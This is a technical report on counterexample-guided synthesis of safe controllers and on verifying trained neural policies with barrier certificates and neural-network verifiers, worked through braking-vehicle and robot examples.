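- An *existential* counterexample is a state in the set where the controller moves, but every move leads outside. It has the form s → (s1 ∨ … ∨ sn), where s1 to sn are all the possible next states. A later proposal that includes s must include at least one of them.
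- A *universal* counterexample is a state in the set where the environment moves and at least one move leads outside. It has the form s → (s1 ∧ … ∧ sn). A later proposal that includes s must include all of them.

Neider and Markgraf illustrate this with a robot on an infinite line. Its position x is a real number, and in each turn it moves one unit to the left or right. The controller chooses the direction when x is in [0, 1), [2, 3) or any other interval that starts at an even number, and the environment chooses it in the intervals between. The robot starts somewhere in [0, 1) and must never go below 0. The learner might make these proposals:

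| Proposed set | Counterexample | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The empty set | 0 (positive) | An initial position is missing |
| The whole line | −1 (negative) | The set includes an unsafe position |
| [0, 1) | 0 → (−1 ∨ 1) (existential) | Both of the controller's moves lead outside |
| [0, 2) | 1 → (0 ∧ 2) (universal) | The environment can move to 2 |
| [0, 3) | None | The set is a winning area |

The paper prints 2 → (1 ∧ 3) as the fourth counterexample, but 2 isn't in the proposed set, so this can't show an exit from that set. In the final set, the controller moves right from [0, 1) and left from [2, 3), and from [1, 2) both of the environment's moves stay inside the set. The learner solved a game with uncountably many states after four counterexamples. It could also have proposed the set of all x ≥ 0, which is the whole winning region and takes only one test to describe.

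QbfWin doesn't need the last two kinds of counterexample. Its set always contains the whole winning region, so it can remove any state from which the environment can force an exit. A learner that proposes sets of any size cannot safely do this, because its set may be too small. When it proposed [0, 1), the controller had to leave the set from 0, but the correct repair was to add positions from [1, 2), not to remove 0. An implication such as 0 → (−1 ∨ 1) lets the learner either remove 0 or add −1 or 1. In Neider and Topcu's tests, the verifier had to return implications in all but one experiment, so learning from positive and negative examples alone would have got stuck.

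### Finding a set that fits the counterexamples

Neider and Topcu's main learner always proposes the smallest automaton that agrees with every counterexample so far. It uses a SAT solver to search for an automaton with one internal state, then two, and so on until the search succeeds. The number of internal states has the same role as N in the clause template.

They also tested a faster learner, based on an older algorithm called RPNI, which doesn't look for the smallest automaton. On a game where one robot has to avoid another, RPNI took 2.3 seconds and the SAT-based learner took 141. But on a game where one robot has to stay close to the other, the SAT-based learner finished in 166 seconds, while RPNI, which isn't guaranteed to ever find a solution, reached the 300-second limit and appeared to be moving away from one.

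For decision trees, Neider and Markgraf reuse a learning algorithm that Ezudheen and colleagues developed for software verification. That algorithm accepts only Horn constraints, which are implications with at most one state on the right-hand side. An existential counterexample such as s → (s1 ∨ s2) isn't a Horn constraint because it has two states on the right. Neider and Markgraf therefore learn the set of excluded states instead. If s1 and s2 are both excluded, then s must be excluded too, which gives the Horn constraint (s1 ∧ s2) → s. The other three kinds of counterexample also turn into Horn constraints. Swapping the "yes" and "no" labels on the leaves of the learned tree then gives the proposed set.

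The choice of tests limits what a tree can describe. In Neider and Markgraf's tool, DT-Synth, each test compares a variable, or the sum or difference of two variables, with a constant. In the braking example with real-valued speed and distance, the edge of the winning region between speeds 2 and 3 is the line d = 2v − 3. None of these tests has a boundary with that slope, so no finite tree describes the region exactly. A tree can still describe the smaller winning area "d ≥ 0 and v ≤ 1", which is enough for a safe controller.

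### When the loop is certain to end

No algorithm can solve every game of this kind. A state can record the entire memory of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and a move can carry out one step of its program. If the unsafe states are those in which the machine has halted, a winning area exists exactly when the machine runs forever. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every machine, whether it runs forever. The argument doesn't require an opponent, since the machine has only one possible move at each step.

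The convergence theorems therefore all assume that some winning area fits the chosen form. Neider and Topcu prove that their SAT-based learner ends with a correct answer if some finite automaton accepts a winning area. Suppose the smallest such automaton has m states. This automaton is consistent with every counterexample the verifier could return, so the learner never has to propose a larger one. There are only finitely many automata with at most m states, and each counterexample rules out the proposal that caused it, so the learner must reach a correct automaton after finitely many rounds.

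A learner can agree with every counterexample and still never find a winning area. In the robot example, it could propose [0, 2), then [0, 4), then [0, 6) and so on. Each of these sets ends in an interval where the environment moves, so the environment can always leave it. Each proposal agrees with all earlier counterexamples, but the learner skips [0, 3) and [0, 5), which are both winning areas. Neider and Markgraf's general theorem, which covers every learner that respects its counterexamples, doesn't rule this out, because it bounds the number of rounds by an ordinal, which can be infinite.

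Their theorem for decision trees is stronger. If the list of tests is finite and some tree over those tests describes a winning area, the loop ends after finitely many rounds, because the trees can describe only finitely many different sets. The result also holds when the tests can compare a variable with any constant, but the learner then needs a technique from Ezudheen and colleagues to avoid endless sequences like the one above.

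The decision-tree framework also requires each state to have finitely many next states, so that every counterexample is a finite list. A push that must be either 0 or 1 meets this condition, but a push that can take any real value between them doesn't.

If no winning area exists, none of these theorems applies. The learner may find that its counterexamples contradict each other, for instance when a chain of implications leads from an initial state to an unsafe one. It can then report that no controller exists. But on an infinite game it may run forever without finding a contradiction. The designer then can't tell whether no controller exists, the template contains no answer, or the search needs more time.

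### Tests on infinite games

Neider and Markgraf compared DT-Synth with three other tools on twelve games over infinite graphs. Seven involved moving robots. The other five were program repair and synchronisation problems, plus two versions of a puzzle about Cinderella. Each tool had 900 seconds per game.

| Tool | Form of the answer | Games solved (of 12) | Total time on solved games |
|---|---|---|---|
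| DT-Synth | Decision tree | 10 | 100.62 s |
| RPNI-Synth | Automaton, not always the smallest | 10 | 185.17 s |
| CONSYNTH | Template written by the user | 9 | 805.33 s |
| SAT-Synth | Smallest automaton | 7 | 195.73 s |

CONSYNTH's total time is misleading, because it spent 765 of its 805 seconds on a single game that no other tool solved. It was also faster than DT-Synth on two of the three program problems. But its users have to supply a template for the controller's strategy, while DT-Synth needs only the game. Some of CONSYNTH's original settings caused crashes or wrong answers on Neider and Markgraf's machine, so they could not reproduce its published results and ran it with its default settings instead.

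The game that only CONSYNTH solved was the Cinderella puzzle with large buckets. Five empty buckets stand in a circle, and each can hold c units of water. In every round, Cinderella's stepmother divides one unit of water among the buckets however she likes, and Cinderella then empties two neighbouring buckets. Cinderella wins if no bucket ever overflows.

For c = 3, CONSYNTH's developers supplied a template that ignores the water levels. It consists of five steps, one for each pair of neighbouring buckets, and the solver only has to choose which step follows each one. One solution is to empty buckets 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 4 and 5, and repeat. This empties every bucket at least once every three rounds, so none can collect more than 3 units.

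Neider and Markgraf then made the template slightly more general:

| Steps in the template | Time to find a strategy |
|---|---|
| 5 (original) | 765.30 s |
| 6 (a second step for buckets 1 and 2) | 1,209.59 s |
| 7 (also a second step for buckets 3 and 4) | None found in 48 hours |

Both larger templates still contain the original solution, so the extra steps only enlarged the search. If each step has one successor, five steps can be connected in 5^5 = 3,125 ways, six in 46,656 and seven in 823,543. The successful template was just large enough to express a solution, and as Neider and Markgraf point out, it is hard to know that such a solution exists before solving the game.

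The same template would be too narrow for smaller buckets. Suppose c = 2 and Cinderella follows a fixed sequence. Her first two turns empty at most four buckets. The stepmother knows the sequence, so she can pour all her water into the fifth, which will contain 3 units after her third pour. Cinderella can win with c = 2, but only if she looks at the water levels.

*GenSys* (Samuel, D'Souza and Komondoor, 2021) later solved the puzzle without a template. The tool computes the winning region by elimination, as SafeWin does, but represents each set as a formula over real numbers and uses an SMT solver to simplify it. It took 0.6 seconds and three passes for c = 3, and the same time for c = 2. For c just below 2, with twenty nines after the decimal point, it proved in 31 seconds that Cinderella can't win. A search over strategy templates could not have shown this, because a failed search doesn't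 rule out strategies outside the template.

The 48-hour failure therefore reflects the difficulty of CONSYNTH's search more than that of the game. But elimination may not terminate on an infinite system. Samuel and colleagues' tool ran forever on a three-bucket version in which only one bucket had to stay within its capacity.

### Getting the form from smaller problems

Some infinite games consist of infinitely many finite ones, such as a robot game that has to work on a grid of any size. *Parameterized Synthesis with Safety Properties* (Markgraf, Hong and colleagues, 2020) uses this structure to give the learner more information. Since the grid never changes size during a run, the verifier can determine whether a state is winning by solving one finite game. If the system can leave the proposed set from some state, the verifier checks whether that state is winning. It then tells the learner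 either to remove the state or to add one of the next states, so it doesn't need to return implications.

If the smallest automaton for the whole winning region has n internal states, this loop ends after at most n proposals. That bound is much better than the one for trying every automaton up to a certain size, but it requires the full winning region to have a finite automaton. Neider and Topcu's method requires a finite automaton for only one winning area. The tool solved all nine test games in 20.82 seconds. DT-Synth solved five, although three of the other four could not be written in its input language. Markgraf and colleagues acknowledge that the games suited their approach.

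Small instances can also suggest the form of the answer. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (Maderbacher and Bloem, 2025) gives the example of a robot that must keep travelling between the two ends of a track in changing wind. The method first solves the problem for a few specific tracks, then compares the resulting programs, keeps the parts they share, and replaces the numbers that differ with expressions in the track's endpoints. A verifier checks whether the general program, together with a proposed proof, works for every track. If not, the verifier returns a track for which the proof fails, and the method solves that case and generalises again. The user doesn't have to write a template, but the problem is still undecidable, so this loop may also run forever.

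## How does the loop apply to a policy that has already been trained?

The methods so far build a controller, but a learned policy already is one. Reinforcement learning, for instance, trains a neural network by rewarding actions that turn out well, and produces a function π that gives a control π(x) for each state x. A proof of safety needs a set of states that the policy never leaves, which training doesn't produce. The loop can search for that set instead of a controller.

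### What gets easier

Write f(x, u, w) for the state that follows x under the control u and the disturbance w. In synthesis, the third condition on a winning area W is:

for every x in W and every w, there is a u such that f(x, u, w) is in W.

Once the policy is fixed, the control is π(x), and the condition becomes:

for every x in W and every w, f(x, π(x), w) is in W.

The second statement no longer contains "there is", because the policy fixes the control. To refute it, a verifier needs to find only one state in W and one disturbance that together lead out of W. It doesn't have to check whether another control would have kept the system inside. A single search is enough, whereas QbfWin needed a solver for quantified formulas and its faster successor needed two SAT solvers. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues,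 2024) notes that such searches are NP-complete for piecewise-linear networks, as SAT is.

The set W is still unknown. If it can be described by a template with parameters k, the template query from synthesis, ∃k ∀x, i ∃c, x′, becomes ∃k ∀x, w. This query has the same form as the program-sketching problem, in which the learner must find one h that works for every input, so CEGIS applies directly.

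| Part of the loop | Building a controller | Checking a trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Initial states, safe states and a model of the motion | The same, with the policy supplying the control |
| Candidate | A set of states | A function whose non-negative values mark a set of states |
| Template | A list of clauses, an automaton or a decision tree | The layout of a neural network, with its weights as parameters |
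| Learner | A SAT solver, or an algorithm that learns trees or automata | Gradient-based training on sampled states and earlier counterexamples |
| Verifier | A QBF solver or two SAT solvers | One search by an SMT solver or a network verifier |
| Counterexample | A state and disturbance for which every control leads out of the set | A state and disturbance for which the policy's own control leads out |

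The order of moves also changes. In the synthesis game, the controller sees each disturbance before it responds, but a trained policy usually doesn't. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) models a network that picks an action first, after which the environment reacts in any way it can. The policy's action therefore has to work against every possible disturbance. At (3, 3) on the braking grid, a controller that sees there is no push can safely brake by only 1, but a policy that can't sense the push has to brake fully every time.

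### Barrier certificates

For systems with real-valued states, the usual way to describe the set is a barrier certificate, an idea from control theory. In discrete time, a function B from states to real numbers is a barrier certificate for the policy π if it meets three conditions:

1. B(x) ≥ 0 for every initial state x.
2. B(x) < 0 for every unsafe state x.
3. If B(x) ≥ 0, then B(f(x, π(x), w)) ≥ 0 for every disturbance w.

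Let W be the set of states where B is non-negative. Condition 1 puts every initial state in W, and condition 2 keeps every unsafe state out. Condition 3 means that the policy never takes the system out of W, while a winning area requires only that some control can keep the system inside. Every barrier certificate therefore defines a winning area, but a given policy may well take the system out of a winning area.

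Every safe policy has a certificate in principle. We can set B to 0 on the states the closed loop can reach and to −1 everywhere else. But that function may be too complicated to write down or check, so a failed search for a certificate doesn't show that the policy is unsafe.

Published definitions differ in their signs and in the third condition. Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, start from the conventional discrete-time version, which in the signs used here never allows B to fall. This is stricter than safety requires. Take the function from the braking example,

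B(d, v) = d − max(0, v − 1) − max(0, v − 2).

When the vehicle moves from (7, 0) to (6, 1), B falls from 7 to 6. This harmless step would violate the conventional condition, but it satisfies condition 3 above.

In continuous time, the third condition concerns the rate at which B changes. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) requires this rate plus B to be non-negative wherever B ≥ 0, so B can fall quickly while it is large but only slowly as it approaches zero. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) checks the direction of motion only where B = 0, since a continuous path can't leave the set without crossing that boundary. A discrete-time system can jump over the boundary, so its check has to cover the whole set.

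A related object, the control barrier certificate, shows that some suitable control exists in every state of the set, and a separate optimisation then finds one while the system runs. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) contrasts this with methods that learn a specific control law and a certificate together, so that the certificate applies to the resulting closed loop. The braking function B can serve as either kind of certificate. It marks the whole winning region, where full braking always works, but whether it certifies a particular policy depends on what that policy does.

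### Three braking policies

Now let distance, speed, braking and push be real numbers. B is a small ReLU network in which two hidden neurons compute max(0, v − 1) and max(0, v − 2), and d also feeds directly into the output. B meets the first two conditions for any policy, because B(7, 0) = 7 and B is negative whenever d is negative. The verifier only has to look for values of d, v and w with B(d, v) ≥ 0 and B(d′, v′) < 0.

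Consider three policies that brake harder as the speed rises or the wall gets closer:

- Policy 1: u = −min(2, max(0, v − d + 1))
- Policy 2: u = −min(2, max(0, 2v − d + 1))
- Policy 3: u = −min(2, max(0, 3v − d + 1))

The controllers differ only in the weight on the speed. Each is a ReLU network with two hidden neurons, since min(2, max(0, z)) equals max(0, z) − max(0, z − 2). Real policies have many more weights, learned through training, but the check has the same form.

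Policy 1 fails at (3, 3), where B = 0 and the vehicle has just enough room to stop. The policy brakes by only 1, a push of 1 cancels the braking, and the vehicle arrives at (0, 3), where B = −3. Full braking would have led to (1, 2), where B is still 0.

Policy 2 brakes fully at (3, 3) and passes there, but it fails at (5, 2), where it doesn't brake at all because 2·2 − 5 + 1 = 0. A push of 1 then takes the vehicle to (2, 3), and B falls from 4 to −1 in one step without ever being 0. A check of the boundary alone would miss this kind of jump. Braking by one third would have been enough to prevent the failure.

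| Policy | Braking at (3, 3) | Braking at (5, 2) | Failures among the 28 winning grid states | Crash from (7, 0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 | Yes, in 4 steps |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Not on the grid, but in 5 steps with real-valued pushes |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | No |

Policy 3 passes everywhere, for every d ≥ 0 and every v from 0 to 3. To prove this, take any such state with B(d, v) ≥ 0. Because d′ = d − v′, the value of B in the next state is the smallest of these three numbers:

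d − v′,  d − 2v′ + 1,  d − 3v′ + 3

All three fall as v′ rises, so it is enough to check the largest push, w = 1. If the vehicle stops, then v′ = 0 and the next value of B is d, which is not negative. If it keeps moving, there are two cases:

- The policy brakes fully. Then v′ = v − 1, and the next value of B is d − (v − 1) − max(0, v − 2). This equals B(d, v), so it is still non-negative.
- The policy brakes less than fully. Then u ≤ 0 and u ≤ −(3v − d + 1), which gives v′ ≤ v + 1 and v′ ≤ d − 2v. The second bound gives v′ ≤ d. Adding the two bounds gives 2v′ ≤ d − v + 1 ≤ d + 1. Adding the first bound twice and the second once gives 3v′ ≤ d + 2. All three numbers are therefore non-negative.

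The proof covers runs of any length and infinitely many states and pushes, although it involves only one step. For larger networks, a solver has to do this case analysis. Policy 3 also makes progress. Under a constant push of 1, the vehicle creeps forward and comes to rest against the wall after nine steps.

### Inductive counterexamples and real violations

The failures at (3, 3) and (5, 2) are inductive counterexamples, which need not be reachable. Starting from rest at distance 7, the vehicle can't reach either state.

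Policy 1 is still unsafe, because it also fails at (4, 2), which the vehicle does reach. Under a constant push of 1, the vehicle follows the same path from (7, 0) to a crash as it did under the earlier rule that coasted until d was 3 or less, so this violation is real. Showing that one counterexample is unreachable therefore doesn't prove a policy safe.

With policy 2, the answer depends on whether we use whole numbers or real numbers. On the grid, the vehicle can reach 16 states from (7, 0), all of them safe. We can correct the certificate without changing the policy by removing (5, 2) and the two states that lead to it, (7, 1) and (7, 2). The remaining 25 states include the start, and the vehicle never leaves them under policy 2.

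With real-valued pushes, policy 2 crashes. Suppose the first push is 0.75 and the next four are 1:

| Step | d | v | B | Braking chosen next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 1 | 6.25 | 0.75 | 6.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.75 | 3.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.75 | −0.75 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 2 |
| 5 | −0.75 | 0.75 | −0.75 | |

At step 2, the policy makes the same mistake as at (5, 2). B turns negative at step 3, two steps before the crash, and by then full braking is too late to prevent it. Testing every whole-number run from the start would have found nothing wrong. The failure at (5, 2) was a useful warning, even though the vehicle never reaches that exact state.

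### When the certificate is wrong

An inductive counterexample can also appear when the policy is safe. Suppose the policy always brakes fully. A vehicle that starts at (7, 0) never moves, so it can't crash. If the learner proposes the simpler candidate B(d, v) = d, which marks all the uncrashed states, the verifier rejects it at (0, 2), one of the four losing states.

No other policy would have done better there, so the candidate set is too large. If we replace it with the two-neuron B, the same policy passes, by the full-braking argument in the proof above.

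A candidate can also be too small. Suppose the learner marks the states with d ≥ 0 and v ≤ 1, which are a winning area. Policy 3 leaves this set when a push takes the vehicle from (6, 1) to (4, 2). Both states are reachable, and braking by 1 would have kept the vehicle inside, but policy 3 never crashes, so the learner should enlarge the set. Proving that the policy is unsafe requires a real violation, not just a reachable counterexample where a better control was available.

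*Bounded model checking* can look for a real violation by following the closed loop from the initial states for k steps and searching for a crash. The solver's formula contains a copy of the network for every step, so it quickly becomes large. If the search finds a crash, no certificate can exist for this policy. If it finds nothing, the policy may still crash after step k.

The counterexamples can also reveal a real violation. Neider and Markgraf's learner needed existential counterexamples because the controller's moves were not yet fixed. With a fixed policy, each disturbance leads from a state s to a single next state s′, so the counterexample is the implication s → s′, meaning that any set containing s must also contain s′. This leaves positive, negative and implication counterexamples, the three kinds that *LimICE* (2026) describes for learning loop invariants, which are conditions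 that stay true each time a program repeats a loop. If a chain of these implications leads from an initial state to an unsafe one, it is an actual run of the closed loop. For policy 1, the chain is (7, 0) → (6, 1) → (4, 2) → (1, 3) → (−1, 2).

We can also try to prove that the suspicious state in a counterexample is unreachable. *Active Learning of Abstract System Models from Traces using Model Checking [Extended]* (2021), which learns models of existing systems, does this with *k-induction*. The method first checks that no run reaches the state in its opening steps, and then that k other states in a row cannot lead to it. If both checks succeed, the system never enters the state, and the verifier can ignore the counterexample. If only the second check fails, we still don't know whether the state is reachable.

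k-induction can also rescue a certificate that fails the ordinary check. Take the policy that always brakes fully and the rejected candidate d ≥ 0:

- With k = 1, the proof fails because (0, 2) leads to a crash.
- With k = 2, it fails because (2, 3) leads to (0, 2) and then to a crash.
- With k = 3, it succeeds. After two steps of full braking the speed is at most 1, so the third step stops the vehicle and it can't move any closer to the wall.

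The vehicle stays at (7, 0) in its first three states, so d ≥ 0 holds forever. Neither the policy nor the candidate had to change, but the check now covers three consecutive steps instead of one. Amir and colleagues use the same method on trained networks. When the solver returns a sequence that doesn't start in an initial state, they treat the result as inconclusive and try a larger k.

Wooding and colleagues build this idea into the certificate. With the sign convention used here, their version lets B fall by up to ε in a single step, as long as B is no lower after k steps than it was at the start. B must then be further below zero at the unsafe states, so that these temporary falls can't bring the system into one.

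The distinction disappears if every state counts as initial. Amir and colleagues make this choice when they check Aurora, a neural network that decides how fast a computer should send data over the internet, because such a controller should recover from any situation. Any sequence that ends in a bad state then violates the specification, even if its first state would never occur on a real computer network.

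| What the follow-up finds | What to change |
|---|---|
| A run from an initial state to an unsafe state | The policy, since no certificate can exist |
| No control could have stayed in the candidate set | The certificate, by removing the state or using a larger k |
| A proof that the state is unreachable | The certificate, or the check, which can exclude this state |
| Another control would have stayed inside, but no crash is known | Either one, because the policy may be unsafe or the set may be badly chosen |

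The last row is often the hardest to resolve. On an infinite system, a longer search may find a crash, or it may run forever.

### Certifying, training together and repairing

The response to a counterexample also depends on the designer's goal. If the goal is to certify a fixed policy, the learner changes only the certificate, so a successful check applies to the policy the designer started with.

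Wooding and colleagues describe how such a learner works for a system whose motion is already fixed. It samples states, computes where each one leads, and trains a network B to reduce a penalty. In this report's notation, each sampled initial state x adds max(0, η − B(x)) to the penalty, where η is a small safety margin, and similar terms cover the other conditions. A penalty of zero shows only that B works on the samples, so a verifier then searches the whole state space and adds any counterexamples to the training data. Even if training never brings the penalty to exactly zero, B can still pass the verifier if the margins are large enough.

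Kranzlmüller and colleagues combine the two steps. Their training computes bounds on B over whole regions instead of single points, so a penalty of zero is already a proof. But if the bounds are too loose, a valid certificate may still have a positive penalty.

The second job is to train the policy and the certificate together. Mandal and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind, Neural Lyapunov Control, which retrains both networks on the counterexamples that an SMT solver returns. This method proves that a system settles at a target, but the loop is the same. Each check still concerns one fixed policy, so verification is no harder than before, but the learner can now change the policy as well as the certificate. In the braking example, it could increase the weight on the speed from 2 to 3 instead of searching for a certificate that doesn't exist for policy 2.

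This brings the method close to synthesis again, with the same risk of producing a safe policy that never moves. The certificate also applies only to the new policy, so it doesn't verify the original one.

The third job is to repair a policy that has failed. A repair can start from a working policy and change it only where the counterexamples require, but fixing one state doesn't guarantee that the policy is safe elsewhere, so the verifier has to check the whole set again after every repair. Policy 2 corrects seven of policy 1's eight failures on the grid, including the one at (3, 3), but the remaining failure still leads to crashes once the pushes are real numbers.

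All of these checks need a model of how the system moves. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) points out that most methods for learning a policy and certificate together assume complete knowledge of the system. Yu and colleagues study repair without such a model. They run the system and monitor it for property violations, in which it reaches an unsafe state, and certificate violations, in which one of the conditions on B fails. Both provide new training data for the policy and the certificate, and the loop stops when the monitor finds no more violations. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this can't guarantee correctness, because the monitor checks only the states it observes.

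Monitoring the certificate can still warn of a crash before it happens. In policy 2's run, B turns negative at step 3 and the vehicle crashes at step 5. But once B is negative, the vehicle has left the winning region, and it may be too late to brake. Yu and colleagues therefore add a second monitor that estimates how much time remains before a violation and warns while B is still positive.

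## How does a verifier search a neural network for violations?

For policy 3, a case analysis by hand ruled out every step from B ≥ 0 to B < 0. For a larger network, the easiest substitute for a proof is to run the policy from many states and watch for failures. A small change to policy 3 shows how this method can miss failures.

### A failure between the test points

Add this bump to the control u that policy 3 chooses:

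2·max(0, 1 − 10·|d − 3.5|)

If the sum is above 0, the new policy outputs 0 instead, so u stays between −2 and 0. The bump is 2 at d = 3.5 and shrinks to 0 at d = 3.4 and d = 3.6. It is 0 at every whole-number distance, so the new policy agrees with policy 3 on all 32 uncrashed grid states. With whole-number pushes the vehicle never leaves the grid, so even a complete search of the grid finds no difference between the two policies.

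At (3.5, 3), policy 3 brakes fully, but the bump cancels the braking. Even without a push, the vehicle moves to (0.5, 3), where full braking is too late to prevent a crash at (−0.5, 1). The vehicle can also reach the bump and crash from its usual start, so this is a real violation. Pushes of 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 1 take it from (7, 0) through (6.5, 0.5), (5, 1.5), (3.5, 1.5) and (1, 2.5) to a crash at (−0.5, 1.5).

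Random testing would soon find this bump, because it covers 1/35 of the distances from 0 to 7. But if a system had six state variables and the bump covered 1/35 of the range of each, a random state would land in it about once in 1.8 billion tries.

### Splitting the network into linear cases

The bump is itself a small ReLU network with three neurons:

2·[max(0, 10d − 34) − 2·max(0, 10d − 35) + max(0, 10d − 36)]

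The verifier's full query also covers the rest of the policy, the vehicle's motion, and B before and after the step, and it contains 12 ReLUs in total. Each ReLU is either on and passes its input through, or off and outputs 0. Once we fix which ReLUs are on, every formula is linear, and a standard linear-programming algorithm either finds a solution or proves that there is none. For instance, suppose d is between 3.4 and 3.5 and policy 3 would brake fully. Then u = 20d − 70, and with suitable on/off settings for the other ReLUs, the algorithm finds the violation d = 3.5, v = 3, w = 0.

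Twelve ReLUs have 4,096 on/off combinations, but many are impossible. The bump's three neurons switch on one after another as d grows, so only four of their eight combinations can occur. An SMT solver sets neurons on or off one at a time and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it records the choices that caused it and never tries them together again. Guy Katz and colleagues adapted this approach to neural networks in 2017 with a solver called Reluplex. It temporarily allows mismatches between a ReLU's input and output, repairs them one at a time, and splits a neuron into its two cases only when repairs keep failing.

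Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choice with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If a ReLU has input z and output y, and z is known to lie between l and h, with l negative and h positive, the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ h·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and a = 0 forces y = 0. The solver first lets a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem linear but too permissive. If this version has no solution, there is no violation. Otherwise the solver picks a neuron, tries a = 0 and a = 1 separately, and repeats. Tighter bounds l and h make the permissive version more accurate, which can greatly reduce the amount of splitting.

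Both methods can take exponential time, and probably no method avoids this on every network, because the problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because anyone who knows which neurons are on in a violation can confirm it with one linear program. It is as hard as any problem in NP because a ReLU network can encode a SAT problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test networks that do this with a single hidden layer. One possible encoding lets each input x range from 0 to 1. The clause "x1 or x2 or not x3" becomes the neuron max(0, x3 − x1 − x2), which for inputs of 0 and 1 is positive only if the clause is false. The expression x − max(0, 2x − 1) is zero only when x is 0 or 1. An input that makes all these terms zero therefore solves the SAT problem.

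### Solvers that allow a small error

Many systems involve functions that aren't piecewise linear, such as the sine of a steering angle or the smooth tanh function that some networks use instead of ReLU. Once the sine function is allowed, no algorithm can decide every such formula exactly. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, therefore relax the problem by a small number δ that the user chooses. A *δ-complete* solver gives one of two answers:

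- "Unsat" means that the formula has no solution.
- "δ-sat" means that the formula has a solution if its constraints are loosened by δ, so that x = 0, for example, becomes |x| ≤ δ.

If both are true, the solver may give either answer. This change makes the problem decidable when every variable has a bounded range. Gao and colleagues prove this with a grid so fine that no function in the formula changes by more than δ/4 between neighbouring points. Evaluating the formula approximately at each point is then enough. Practical solvers such as dReal instead use the constraints to shrink a box of possible values, discard the box if nothing is left, and otherwise split it in two.

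The verifier searches for a violation, so "unsat" proves that the certificate is valid, while "δ-sat" may be a false alarm. The original policy 3, without the bump, can trigger a false alarm. From (3, 3), full braking against a push of 1 leads to (1, 2), where B is exactly 0. The condition holds with zero margin, so the loosened formula has a solution there for any positive δ. The solver may therefore report a violation that doesn't exist, however small δ is.

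Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) face the same difficulty in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, where they use dReal to check a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that must fall along every run until the system settles at its target. The energy hardly changes near the target, so they exclude a tiny ball around the target from the check and choose δ much smaller than the ball. Any remaining false alarms become extra training points. These can't make a wrong Lyapunov function pass, but a recurring false alarm could stop the loop from ever accepting a correct one.

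*Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) extends δ-complete solving to formulas that also contain "for every". Its solver runs a counterexample loop internally, so it can handle some control-synthesis problems directly.

### Bounding a whole region at once

SMT and mixed-integer solvers scale poorly to large networks. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to the solvers' limited use of graphics processors. The verifier it describes, α,β-CROWN, instead computes bounds on the network's output over a whole box of inputs. If even the worst value within those bounds is acceptable, the box contains no violation.

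The original policy 3 is small enough to do this by hand. Take a vehicle at d = 4 with any speed from 0 to 3, and assume the worst push, w = 1. Ignoring the limits at 0 and 3, the next speed is

s = v + 1 − n1 + n2, where n1 = max(0, 3v − 3) and n2 = max(0, 3v − 5).

B stays non-negative if s is at most 7/3, or about 2.33. The simplest method bounds each term of s separately. Since v is at most 3, n1 is at least 0 and n2 is at most 4, s is at most 3 + 1 − 0 + 4 = 8. This bound is far too loose because it combines the value of n1 at low speed with the value of n2 at high speed.

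*Linear bound propagation* keeps each bound as a function of v. Over this range, n2 lies on or below the straight line that joins its end values, 4v/3. The other neuron, n1, is at least a·(3v − 3) for any slope a between 0 and 1. Substituting both gives

s ≤ v + 1 − a·(3v − 3) + 4v/3.

Every choice of a gives a valid bound, so the program can search for the best one. With a = 7/9, the terms in v cancel, leaving s ≤ 10/3. This is better than 8 but still above 7/3, so the check is inconclusive. Now split the range at v = 1.5:

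- For v from 0 to 1.5, n2 is always 0. With a = 1/3, the bound becomes s ≤ v + 1 − (v − 1) = 2.
- For v from 1.5 to 3, n1 is exactly 3v − 3, and the line above n2 is 8v/3 − 4. The bound becomes s ≤ 2v/3, which is at most 2.

| Speeds | Method | Bound on the next speed | Enough? (needs 2.33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Each term separately | 8 | No |
| 0 to 3 | Linear bounds | 3.33 | No |
| 0 to 1.5 | Linear bounds | 2 | Yes |
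| 1.5 to 3 | Linear bounds | 2 | Yes |

Bounding the two halves proves the condition for every speed in the range, and 2 is also the true maximum. Bounding, splitting and bounding again is called *branch and bound*. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor.

Unlike a grid of tests, the bounds can't miss the bump. Any box that contains (3.5, 3) contains a violation, so no valid bound will clear it, however small the box. But boxes can remain unresolved even when the policy is correct. At (3, 3), where B has no margin, a crude bound on a small box will usually dip slightly below 0. A tool can then split a neuron into its on and off cases instead of splitting the box. After finitely many such splits, a ReLU network is linear on each piece.

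In continuous time, the condition concerns B's rate of change, so the verifier also has to bound the network's derivatives. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) derives such bounds for ReLU and smooth networks, and splits only the regions where the result is inconclusive. The paper reports that this method handles larger networks than SMT-based checks of the same kind of certificate.

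### Finding violations and proving that there are none

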